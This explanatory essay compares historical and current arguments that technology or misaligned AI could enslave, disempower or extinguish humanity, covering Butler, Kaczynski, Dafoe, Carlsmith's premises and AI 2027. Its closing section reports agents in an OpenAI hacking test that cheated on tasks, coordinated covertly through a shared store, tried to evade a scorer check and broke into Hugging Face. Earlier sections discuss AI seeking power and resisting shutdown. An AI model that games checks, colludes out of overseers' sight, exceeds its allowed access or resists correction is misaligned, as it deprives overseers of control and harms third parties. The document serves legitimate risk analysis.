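# Could Technology Disempower Humanity? Scenarios of Enslavement and Extinction Compared with AI Catastrophic-Risk Analyses

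## Extinction, enslavement and disempowerment defined

Human disempowerment means that humanity as a whole loses real influence over what happens to it. For more than a century and a half, writers have warned that technology could cause this or end the human species. In 1863 a New Zealand newspaper, The Press, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter in which the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". Butler was thinking of clocks and steam engines. Most of the discussion today concerns artificial intelligence (AI), and much of it takes place among philosophers and computer scientists.

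"The end of humanity", "enslavement" and "loss of control" mean different things, and each can refer to outcomes that differ in who survives, who rules, and whether anyone can undo the result. These differences matter before any argument starts, because evidence for one outcome is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

### Three endpoints

The broadest term is existential catastrophe. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is therefore only one kind of existential catastrophe. Toby Ord's *The precipice* (2020) sorts these catastrophes by the outcome humanity would be stuck with: a world without people, a world without civilization, or a civilization that still functions but can never escape some terrible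 form. The definition remains open to dispute, and Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* compares four broad approaches to it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints. Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Irreversible collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilization, although people may still be alive. Permanent disempowerment means that people have lost meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and have no realistic way to regain it, although they may still be numerous and prosperous.

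Extinction, collapse and disempowerment can each happen without the others. Ord, in an interview with Fitch, described a catastrophe that ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever. That would be collapse without extinction, and nobody need rule over the foragers. Disempowerment alone could mean billions of healthy people living in a rich economy where machines make every important decision. Extinction could come while parliaments and power stations were still working, for instance through the engineered virus that Bostrom imagines, which spreads unnoticed for a long time and then kills. Extinction would then end civilization and human influence too, so disempowerment is a separate endpoint only if people survive.

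These distinctions make some claims much harder to defend. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. People are spread across the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so an argument for extinction has to explain what would kill the last survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask which barriers would have to fail in each proposed pathway. Death tolls are almost useless for measuring disempowerment, which could be complete without any deaths. Sienicki and Sienicki count extinction as existential because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects. Someone who accepted machine descendants as a continuation of humanity would have to classify some cases differently.

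### What "enslavement" can mean

"Enslavement" is a vivid but imprecise term in this literature. Writers use it to mean rule by machines, rule by the people who own the machines, or a dependence on machines so deep that nobody can practically refuse to use them.

Butler had rule by machines in mind when he wrote that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and he expected the machines to treat us kindly. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, at least hoped for the same, remarking in 1970 that computers, once in control, might keep us as pets if we were lucky. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) argues that even kind machines would dominate us. It uses the political philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices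 the other could make. Interference is arbitrary when the stronger party need not take account of the interests or opinions of those it affects. Because the definition requires only the capacity to interfere, a dog is dominated even if its owner never interferes with it, and people who lived alongside a far more intelligent and benevolent machine would be in the same position.

Sparrow argues that even if engineers could guarantee a machine's benevolence, it would still dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. People would be free only if the machine could not act against their interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. This argument will not persuade readers who think people are free whenever nobody actually interferes with them, since they would not consider a well-treated population enslaved.

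The owners of machines could rule everyone else even if the machines had no goals of their own. The best-known description of this scenario is by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) reprinted the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy called Kaczynski's crimes murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning and felt compelled to confront it. Kaczynski supposes that machines can do all work better than people. He argues that if humans keep control of the machines, a tiny elite will control the large systems and no longer need anyone else's labour. The elite might exterminate the rest, reduce their numbers by lowering the birth rate, or look after them like domestic animals. Ord's "world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime takes over the globe and holds people in extremely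 constrained lives, is similar. Some humans remain in charge in both scenarios, so "power concentration" describes them better than the disempowerment of humanity as a whole.

In Kaczynski's other scenario, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions turn out better, until society becomes too complex for anyone to run unaided and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". He says explicitly that the machines do not seize power and that people do not knowingly hand it over. Butler had already made the same point jokingly when he called for the destruction of every machine, then added that if his readers found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. Pettit's definition fits this case badly, since there may be nobody who stands ready to interfere, only the harm that refusing the machines would cause. "Disempowerment" is the better word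 because it describes what people have lost without assuming that they have a master.

### When AI gains power, do people lose it?

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) argues in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* that AI systems could gain a great deal of power without people losing any, depending on which kind of power is meant. He distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do things, from power-over, the capacity to make others do what they otherwise would not. When one party has illegitimate power over another, the other party is worse placed by definition. But one party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, grows rich and can do more, and so can the patients. The standard argument that AI systems will seek power rests on the observation that money, technology and resources help with almost any goal, so it concerns power-to and does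 not by itself show that people would lose power.

Bales then distinguishes three kinds of loss people might suffer. Domination is illegitimate power over them. A good basketball coach has power over the team but does not dominate it, because the team consents to that power and benefits from it. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilization. A world under one human dictator would be dreadful, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense, because a human would still be shaping civilization.

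Bales assumes that AI systems acquire substantial power and examines what else would have to be true for humanity to lose power as a result. The systems might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Both reasons apply only within what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where the systems are strong enough to control people but still weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance. Even inside the zone, force would have to work better than trade. Countries often do better by buying from a neighbour than by invading it, and an AI system that attacked people would face retaliation, perhaps with other AI systems on the human side.

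A second route does not require the Goldilocks zone. AI systems that do not aim to control anyone could still take the resources people need to live. The scope of their goals matters most here. A trading program that has to give advice on one share within the next minute needs very little, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no end date, could use everything there is. Open-ended goals like this could turn a modest loss into a radical one, though they need not always do so. Bales describes a future in which AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and leave most of Earth's resources to humans, who then flourish at home with no say in the larger civilization. Bales leaves partly open whether this counts as disempowerment.

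Bales finds the case for human disempowerment fairly strong if AI systems become far more capable than people and pursue such unbounded goals. But Bales considered the arguments for expecting both speculative and the question unsettled. That seems the right way to divide the problem, though the analysis covers only AI systems that actively seize power, and not the possibility that people lose influence because they are no longer needed.

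### Why permanence matters more than delegation

A country that lets software set its interest rates has delegated a serious decision, but it has given up very little if the legislature can still repeal the arrangement and enough economists still know how to do the job. People routinely delegate decisions to pilots and surgeons without anyone considering it a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that meaningful influence requires only a practical ability to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements behind them, not supervision of every action.

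The loss of that ability is existential if it is permanent. In 2002, Bostrom distinguished endurable harms from terminal ones. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, and terminal for many of its victims, but endurable for humanity, which could eventually recover. His examples of terminal harm include permanent enslavement. Ord adds that societies usually learn by trial and error, but after a catastrophe with no recovery, nobody could apply the lesson.

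*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and argues that this condition could become effectively irreversible. According to the paper, even the worst regimes in history depended on human labour and obedience, which left people some influence over them, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. If machines did the work, that limit might no longer hold.

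Permanence is hard to prove, however, which weakens confident claims on either side. Sienicki and Sienicki use *H* for how much influence people have at a given moment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *Q* for the probability that people keep or regain their influence, given that some hazardous process has occurred. The chance of permanent loss is therefore 1 − *Q*. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, but the notation makes clear that one can't be inferred from the other. A society could have little influence today but good prospects of recovering it, or it could keep its elections and its formal right to overrule the machines while its real chance of overruling them shrank towards zero. Failure to recover by a particular date is weak evidence of permanent loss without a reason to think that recovery would remain impossible.

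### Alignment, AGI and the agents of 2026

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers or users want, whether or not what they want is good. A perfectly aligned system would serve a tyrant as well as a hospital. Most writers use the word only for AI systems, but Kulveit and colleagues also apply it to economies and states, calling each aligned to the extent that it satisfies human wants.

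Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Superintelligence, the term Bostrom and Sparrow use, greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. Some of the scenarios depend on one or the other, but others do not, because many narrower systems that are widely used and have authority over important decisions could already be difficult to oversee.

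AI developers now build agents, AI systems that choose their own intermediate steps, act through software tools, check the results and continue without asking for approval each time. In the summer of 2026, agents in a test at OpenAI unexpectedly found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and spent days inside the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. One intrusion falls far short of control over a society, but it makes AI cooperation against human wishes much less hypothetical than when Bales wrote.

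The main views differ over how humanity would reach any of these outcomes. An old tradition that includes Butler and Kaczynski holds that technology develops as a system with its own direction and eventually rules its makers. Bostrom and many AI safety researchers fear a takeover, in which AI systems with goals nobody intended seize power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without a takeover, through a long series of ordinary decisions to replace people with AI or delegate to it. Others worry most about a small group using AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Many futures studies treat the outcome as open, with governance as the deciding factor. Critics reply that these scenarios depend on a series of speculative assumptions, and that machines have no inborn drive to dominate.

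## The older argument that technology comes to rule its makers

Butler's and Kaczynski's warnings rest on what scholars call technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Its proponents have to explain how technology could have a direction without having a will, and the main writers in this tradition gave quite different explanations.

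### From Butler's machines to Ellul's technique

Butler borrowed the explanation from Darwin. His letter to The Press describes machines as a new kingdom of life, after plants and animals, in which usefulness to people works like natural selection. People make more of the machines that serve them well and stop making the others, so the machines need no plan of their own. Butler imagined watches driving clocks to extinction in this way.

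The letter is half a joke. In it, Butler expected the machines to be kind because they would need people to feed them, repair them and above all build new ones. Their kindness would therefore last only as long as that need, a condition that matters for the whole later debate. Butler admitted that machines might one day reproduce without help, since people had every interest in bringing that about, but he thought the day very remote. As evidence that machines were already gaining power over people, he noted that more and more men spent their lives tending them. This evidence is weak, since a man who stoked a steam engine in 1863 was taking orders from its owner.

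The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, writing in the middle of the twentieth century, was concerned with *la technique*, his term for any method that people adopt because it is efficient, including ways of running an office or a campaign. His argument did not depend on machines being alive. *Alternatives to Technological Determinism*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, summarises his view that efficiency drives everything and that even people who reject one technique must apply another to do so. A country that bans a pesticide, for instance, needs inspectors, laboratories and a database. Ellul accepted that people make choices, but thought they did so under pressure and always chose technique. Still, he was not a strict determinist. According to a companion set of notes, *Technological Determinism*, he thought technology was taking on an unstoppable character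 but was not necessarily unstoppable.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner makes a more modest claim in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He accepts that people may control each invention but argues that nobody controls their combined effect. In his view, much of modern change is drift, the accumulation of unintended consequences to which people adapt. Their children are born into the resulting system and assume that is how the world is. This is a good account of how people could lose control without anyone taking it from them, but it gives no reason why drift should end in servitude rather than in something harmless or even pleasant.

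### Kaczynski's dependence argument

Theodore Kaczynski, a former assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley who had moved to a cabin in Montana, murdered three people and wounded 23 others with bombs between 1978 and 1995. He got his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, published by threatening to kill more people. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, first read the manifesto's passage about intelligent machines in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did not name Kaczynski as the author until the next page.

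The part of the passage about dependence can be set out in steps:

1. Computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can.
2. Society and its problems keep getting more complex.
3. Where a machine's decisions bring better results, people let the machine decide.
4. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make.
5. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would be suicidal.

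The machines are then in effective control. The alternative is that a tiny elite keeps control of the machines and rules everyone else, whose work it no longer needs.

The argument is strongest where it claims that people will delegate whenever it helps, since each act of delegation can be sensible. It is weakest in its last step, from dependence to control. People already depend on systems that no one person understands, such as the electricity grid. Turning the grid off for a year would kill a great many people, yet hardly anyone would say that it governs a country. Its users can dismiss the operators, rebuild it a piece at a time and buy power from someone else. People can depend on machines in general without depending on the decisions of particular ones. Kaczynski would have to show that people could no longer replace one system with another, or take decisions back in stages, and he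 offers no argument for that in the passage.

Besides the loss of human work, Kaczynski supports the elite branch with a prediction that improved techniques will give the elite greater control over the masses, and with the remark that a tiny elite already controls the large systems. He doesn't argue for the prediction in the passage, and his remark leaves out elections, courts and public ownership, which give other people some control over those systems. The elite branch could also turn into the first branch, because an elite that kept control would face the same complexity as everyone else and so would have the same reasons to let the machines decide.

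Joy found a different route to a similar outcome in the work of Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec supposed a completely free market in which robot industries compete with one another for matter, energy and space, bidding up prices until people can't afford the necessities of life. In this scenario people are outbid by the machines without having delegated anything to them. Moravec compared their fate with that of South America's marsupials, most of which died out after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. He thought this outcome could be delayed, because governments can tax the robots' output and might use the revenue to support people in high style, perhaps for a long while.

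Joy most feared self-replication. Engineered organisms, tiny robots and intelligent machines might all copy themselves, so a small group or a single laboratory accident could do damage on a scale that had once required a state. This fear is more about extinction than about technology ruling people. But Joy shared the older writers' sense that a project can gain its own momentum, and gave the atomic bomb as an example. The physicists at Los Alamos began work because they feared Hitler would get the weapon, and they continued after Germany had surrendered.

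Even so, Joy did not think the outcome was settled. He proposed "relinquishment", an agreement to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, and pointed out that the United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally. This precedent shows that a powerful state can turn down a technology, but it is an easy case because the American government had concluded that its enemies could copy such weapons cheaply and that the weapons would leave the country less safe. Joy conceded that technologies with large commercial uses would be much harder to give up, and that checking compliance would require inspection on an unprecedented scale.

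Brown and Duguid answered Joy by recalling the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a small nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse, neither of which happened. They thought Joy had focused on the technology and overlooked the society around it, which is a fair criticism of any forecast that gives a date. But the dependence argument gives no date, so failed forecasts do little to weaken it.

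### What survives Moen's criticism

Philosophers mostly ignored Kaczynski's theory. David Skrbina discussed it in some detail and was sympathetic to the ideas, but did not endorse the violence. In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Moen (2019) set out to give the theory the careful criticism it had lacked, and concluded that the theory as a whole should be rejected.

Moen objects mainly to the values behind the theory. Kaczynski lists the harms of technology and leaves out the benefits, such as vaccines, sewers and a global life expectancy that has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. Moen suspects that this is not an oversight. Kaczynski concedes that "primitive man" was powerless against disease, but replies that people could accept the risk stoically because disease was nobody's fault. He doesn't allow people in industrial societies the same consolation, so he judges two equally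 hopeless situations very differently depending on whether technology caused them. He also gives no weight to the freedom to leave for the woods, which he used himself, because society grants it. Technology can't meet these standards, and Kaczynski never argues for them.

Moen also argues that the theory contradicts itself. Kaczynski insists that no society can predict its own course over any length of time, yet he is sure that an industrial society has only two possible futures, extinction or a life like that of domestic animals. His call for revolutionaries to destroy industrial civilization also conflicts with his belief that groups which restrain their use of technology lose out to groups that don't. By his own reasoning, any country that didn't join the revolution would come to dominate those that did.

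Two of Kaczynski's worries do not depend on his values. One is that people cannot foresee the long-term effects of what they are building, just as nobody foresaw that the printing press would set off the Reformation. The other is about coordination, because a group that holds back from a useful technology gives an advantage to groups that go ahead. Moen notes that defenders of human enhancement, at the opposite end of the debate from Kaczynski, have come to share such worries. Bostrom fears a race to build AI before anyone knows how to handle it. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), argue that human moral psychology evolved for small tribes with spears and cannot cope with modern powers. All three want stronger institutions and more international cooperation, and they think a very good technological future is possible.

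Moen perhaps concedes too much when he agrees with Kaczynski that control requires prediction, and says that technological progress has in this sense always been out of control. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast because it corrects errors as they arise. Societies have handled many technologies the same way, for example by regulating chimneys after noticing smog. Ignorance of the future is dangerous mainly where mistakes can't be corrected afterwards, so the worry about prediction depends heavily on irreversibility. The worry about coordination depends on it less, because a society can see where a race is heading and still be unable to leave it.

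### Why should technology have a direction at all?

From about the 1980s, historians and sociologists of technology known as social constructivists rejected this whole tradition. They studied how particular technologies came about, and in each case found people with interests and ideas making decisions. Early bicycles, for example, came in many competing designs, and the one that won was not inevitable. The constructivists argued that "technology" is an abstraction, which writers like Ellul had mistaken for something that acts on its own.

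The political scientist Allan Dafoe encountered this view as a doctoral student at Cornell, where he was told that determinism was a straw man that no serious scholar defended. Dafoe thought this left some large patterns unexplained. The deeper archaeologists dig, the simpler the societies they generally find. The number of transistors on a chip grew along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale for decades, whoever was in charge. Dafoe compares the constructivists to scientists who know that wind and thrown stones make waves. These scientists dismiss a colleague's observation that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead, which is a real pattern even though the colleague can't explain it.

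Dafoe offered an explanation called "military–economic adaptationism" in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) and repeated it in a 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Any group is free to ignore a new technology. But a group needs resources to sustain and spread its way of life, so it has to compete with its neighbours in trade and, sooner or later, in war. If one group adopts a technique that gives it an advantage, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Opponents of determinism often said that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replied that military and economic competition "forces us through" it.

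Military competition can produce this result even if nobody wants it, and without a war each time. Governments imagine how a conflict would go and reform in advance, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid finding its faults in a crash. This helps explain why a historian working from letters and minutes sees so little of the pressure. The officials had already absorbed it, so it looks like their own ambition.

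Dafoe's clearest case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for more than two centuries, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was largely lost. The samurai kept their position. Then in 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan's new rulers set out to learn everything they could from the West. The Japanese had made a real choice, and it lasted until foreigners were able and willing to overturn it.

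Dafoe selected his single case for its clarity, so it cannot show how often this happens. Milner and Solstad offer broader support in *Technological Change and the International System*, arguing that competition among states makes leaders more willing to enact policies that speed up the adoption of technology, because they want to avoid attack or coercion. Their evidence concerns how fast countries adopt technology and doesn't show whether they lose control of it. Military history could provide more evidence, but *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into determinist explanations without noticing. A history that assumes determinism can't count as independent evidence for it.

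Dafoe acknowledges that the mechanism has limits. It works best on a large scale and over long periods, so he thinks determinists and constructivists can both be right about different questions. People remain free to make day-to-day choices and to decide many details of design. The mechanism also needs rivals who can reach one another. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Japan was protected by the sea and would have had far less freedom on the steppes of Asia, and that Britain, with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, hardly designs its cities around the fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, but he thinks the fear of falling behind an adversary still influences domestic politics in almost every country. This suggests that rivals could stop the mechanism by making and enforcing an agreement. The shoguns, for example, could suppress gunmaking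 because they had authority over every potential rival inside Japan.

Constructivists reply that what Dafoe calls competitive pressure could equally be an ideology of capitalism or of military greatness, since the pressure mostly works through what people believe about their rivals. They also argue, now about AGI as well, that when powerful people call a technology inevitable, they excuse their own decisions and discourage everyone else from imagining an alternative. Dafoe answers that reformers who ignore structural constraints will waste their effort where those constraints are strongest. Both points can be true, since one government may invoke a race that barely exists while another is in a real one. Claims of inevitability therefore have to be checked case by case.

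There may also be more alternatives in history than Dafoe's examples suggest. The essay *No True Scotland* collects cases of premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways, and concludes that the viable paths are broader and more numerous than people tend to assume. It also questions whether these cases apply to the modern world, where ideas and armies travel faster. If Dafoe is right, they should apply less as societies come into closer contact.

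If the mechanism works as Dafoe describes, it pushes technology towards whatever helps a society outcompete others, whether or not that is good for the people in it. Dafoe notes that the health and welfare of the median person probably fell for a long stretch after the invention of farming, but farming still spread. The older writers made a stronger claim, that technology ends up ruling its makers. Competition leads to that only if societies that leave people out of their decisions outcompete those that include them. This would have been hard to believe for most of history, when armies and workshops needed people. It is much more plausible if machines can do all the work, which is why the older argument has come back with AI.

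### Old and new in the arguments about AI

AI risk analyses most obviously inherit the older argument's concern about dependence. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence through ordinary acts of delegation, much as in Kaczynski's first scenario, but they don't share his values or his remedy. Critics call their account deterministic, a charge also made against the older argument. Kaczynski's other scenario, in which an elite controls the machines, survives in the worry about concentration of power.

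Butler and Kaczynski saw irreversibility as a reason to destroy the machines before it was too late, whereas some people now treat it as something to prevent by design. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present a plan under which the United States and China would agree to slow AI development, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Even in this slower future, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan differs greatly from Joy's relinquishment, and its supporters would have to keep people influential while most of their work disappeared.

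A newer option, between destroying a technology and accepting it, is to change the order in which technologies arrive. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe gives the example of the seatbelt, which someone could have invented before the car. People working on AI safety are betting on this approach. Dafoe supports the bet but lists reasons for doubt. People must identify two workable paths, foresee where each one leads, and find work that the market would not have paid for anyway. Companies already have a strong commercial motive to make their AI systems do what customers ask, so some safety research may only produce results a couple of years earlier than they would have come otherwise.

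Kaczynski thought that decisions would become too complex for people, but they can also become too fast. In the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs that each followed a sensible rule triggered one another and wiped out enormous sums on paper before emergency stops halted trading. Dafoe and Wiblin discussed the same dynamic between armies run by AI, where a confrontation that once took weeks of meetings might be over in minutes, and nobody could cancel the result the way exchanges can cancel trades.

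Butler's machines needed people to build and repair them, and Ellul's technique had no aims. Kaczynski wrote that it is impossible to guess how machines left to make their own decisions would behave. The largest change since then is that AI researchers now try to predict what goals such machines would pursue and why they might come to seek power.

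## The argument that misaligned AI could take power

Most theorists of AI takeover argue that a machine could have a practical reason to gain power whatever its goal, even if it had no urge to dominate. Similarly, someone building a hospital and someone building a casino both need land and money. If the machine's goal was one that nobody intended, people might then be in its way.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

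Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Bostrom made it well known in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), building on work by Stephen Omohundro. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a careful version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system has a goal, in the thin sense that it chooses actions by how well it expects them to bring about some result.
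2. The result lies far enough off that the system has to plan many steps ahead.
3. Money, computing power, information and access to other machines make most long plans more likely to succeed.
4. The plan will probably fail if someone switches the system off or changes its goal.
5. The system understands the world well enough to take account of all this.
6. Unless its goal or its training rules such actions out, the system will therefore tend to gather resources and to stop people from interfering.

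Bostrom lists five intermediate goals: staying in existence, keeping the same final goal, becoming more capable, developing better technology and acquiring resources. An AI could pursue all of them without hating people, who matter in this argument because they might obstruct the system or compete with it for resources. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with the fallout from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid the clean-up.

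Most misaligned behaviour would be far less serious than an attempt to take power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its goal, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. That could do real harm but would not threaten humanity. The system would start to pose that kind of danger if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid.

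In an early OpenAI experiment, two teams of simple AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Both teams learned to take control of the objects, although neither was rewarded for touching them. The hiders locked away ramps they had no use for so that the seekers couldn't climb in. The experiment was only a game, and nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour, but it shows how competition over resources can arise from a goal that doesn't refer to them.

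One objection is that many people have long-range goals but never try to rule anyone. Carlsmith replies that this is largely because of their circumstances. Most people won't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Ordinary people are restrained by laws, scruples and rivals about as able as themselves, and a very capable machine might have none of these restraints. Critics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker add that human ambition came from evolution, and machines didn't evolve. But the argument rests on the usefulness of power, so it would apply to any planner, whether or not it evolved.

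A better objection is that training might produce systems that never consider seizing power. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible but calls it "a delicate dance", because such a system would have to plan hard towards a bad goal, understand that power would help, and still pass over every plan that involved taking it. Instrumental convergence establishes that there is an incentive to seek power. It doesn't establish how strong that incentive is compared with what training can do, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

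### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, restated the general worry as six premises about the period up to 2070. They concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

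| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
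| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%.

The total is a product, so it changes in proportion to the probability of each premise. If the probability that safe systems are much harder to build were 10% instead of 40%, the total would be 1.3%; at 80%, it would be 10.3%. Someone who now considers the first two premises certain and leaves the others unchanged gets 9.9%. Only the third or fifth premise could double the total on its own, so the main dispute is over whether alignment is hard and whether people could contain a failure. Carlsmith's total ranged from about 1% with low figures for all the premises to about 40%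 with high ones.

Changing one premise at a time is a little artificial, because evidence that alignment is harder than expected would probably also make failures look more common and harder to correct. Long chains also tend to bias the total downward, since people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain and each extra premise lowers the product. The product also leaves out catastrophes that happen even though one of the premises is false. Carlsmith knew about these problems and admitted that the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood. The chain is much more useful for finding which premises people disagree about than for settling those disagreements.

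Some of the premises break down into questions that researchers can investigate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists several, including whether AI systems will know they are AI systems and whether they will be able to tell training from real use. A system would need to tell the two apart to behave well only in training.

### Firmer conclusions and earlier dates

In 2024 the philosopher Leonard Dung defended a stronger conclusion, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The argument is deductive. Humanity can build AI capable of disempowering it. If it can, it will, because the commercial and military rewards are large and the technology will spread to many countries and companies. At least one of these systems will be misaligned. That system will try to disempower humanity, because doing so is useful for a wide range of goals, and it will succeed.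 Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment, since an advanced AI that didn't need human labour would have little reason to keep powerless people alive.

The last step is almost true by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in the first premise, where Dung has to show that people will be able to build a machine they can't resist. Carlsmith asked separately whether power-seeking would overcome human resistance, and put the chance at 40%. Dung relies partly on the observation that humans came to dominate other mammals by being cleverer. Carlsmith finds that comparison suggestive but weak, because chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice, and because people can shape the machines they build, whereas chimpanzees had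 no say in how humans evolved.

Dung also invites readers to assign their own probabilities to the premises. Someone who gave each of the four substantive premises 80% would get 41% for the conclusion, which is far above Carlsmith's figure but well below the certainty that "will" implies.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, are more certain still. In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, they argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity as easily as a modern chess program beats the best human players. The sympathetic *Book Review* explains that the title's claim concerns superintelligence built under roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques. The reviewer agrees with the claim, but would put "probably" before "dies". In Carlsmith's terms, Yudkowsky and Soares treat everything from the third premise onwards as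 close to certain once the machine is clever enough. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky had already announced "death with dignity" as the institute's new strategy in 2022, in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, gives a timeline for an AI takeover. In it, AI automates AI research, each generation builds a better one, and a misaligned superintelligence exists by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings. In one, the leading American company keeps racing against China, and AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems that it can understand and control, which leaves a small committee with enormous power.

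The forecasters have since moved their dates both later and earlier. The dates moved later during 2025, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported an update that put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, with no date for human extinction. The forecasting company FutureSearch, whose staff had studied the original forecast, says that two of the forecasters then "snapped back" in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Automated coding here means the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. A later revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates slightly earlier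 again and estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. This revision assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

These revisions mainly affect Carlsmith's first premise. If powerful systems arrive sooner, people have less time to learn from mistakes, which makes the later premises somewhat more likely. But a correct forecast of when AI will write all the code would not show that the AI was misaligned, let alone that it would kill anyone.

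### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Until recently, the evidence that AI systems would pursue unintended goals in dangerous ways came mostly from games and small experiments, but in July 2026 it came from a real attack. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a hacking test. Each agent was supposed to work alone to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

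Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of one another in a shared software store, and turned part of it into a message board that about 1,200 agents eventually used. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had not switched on, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

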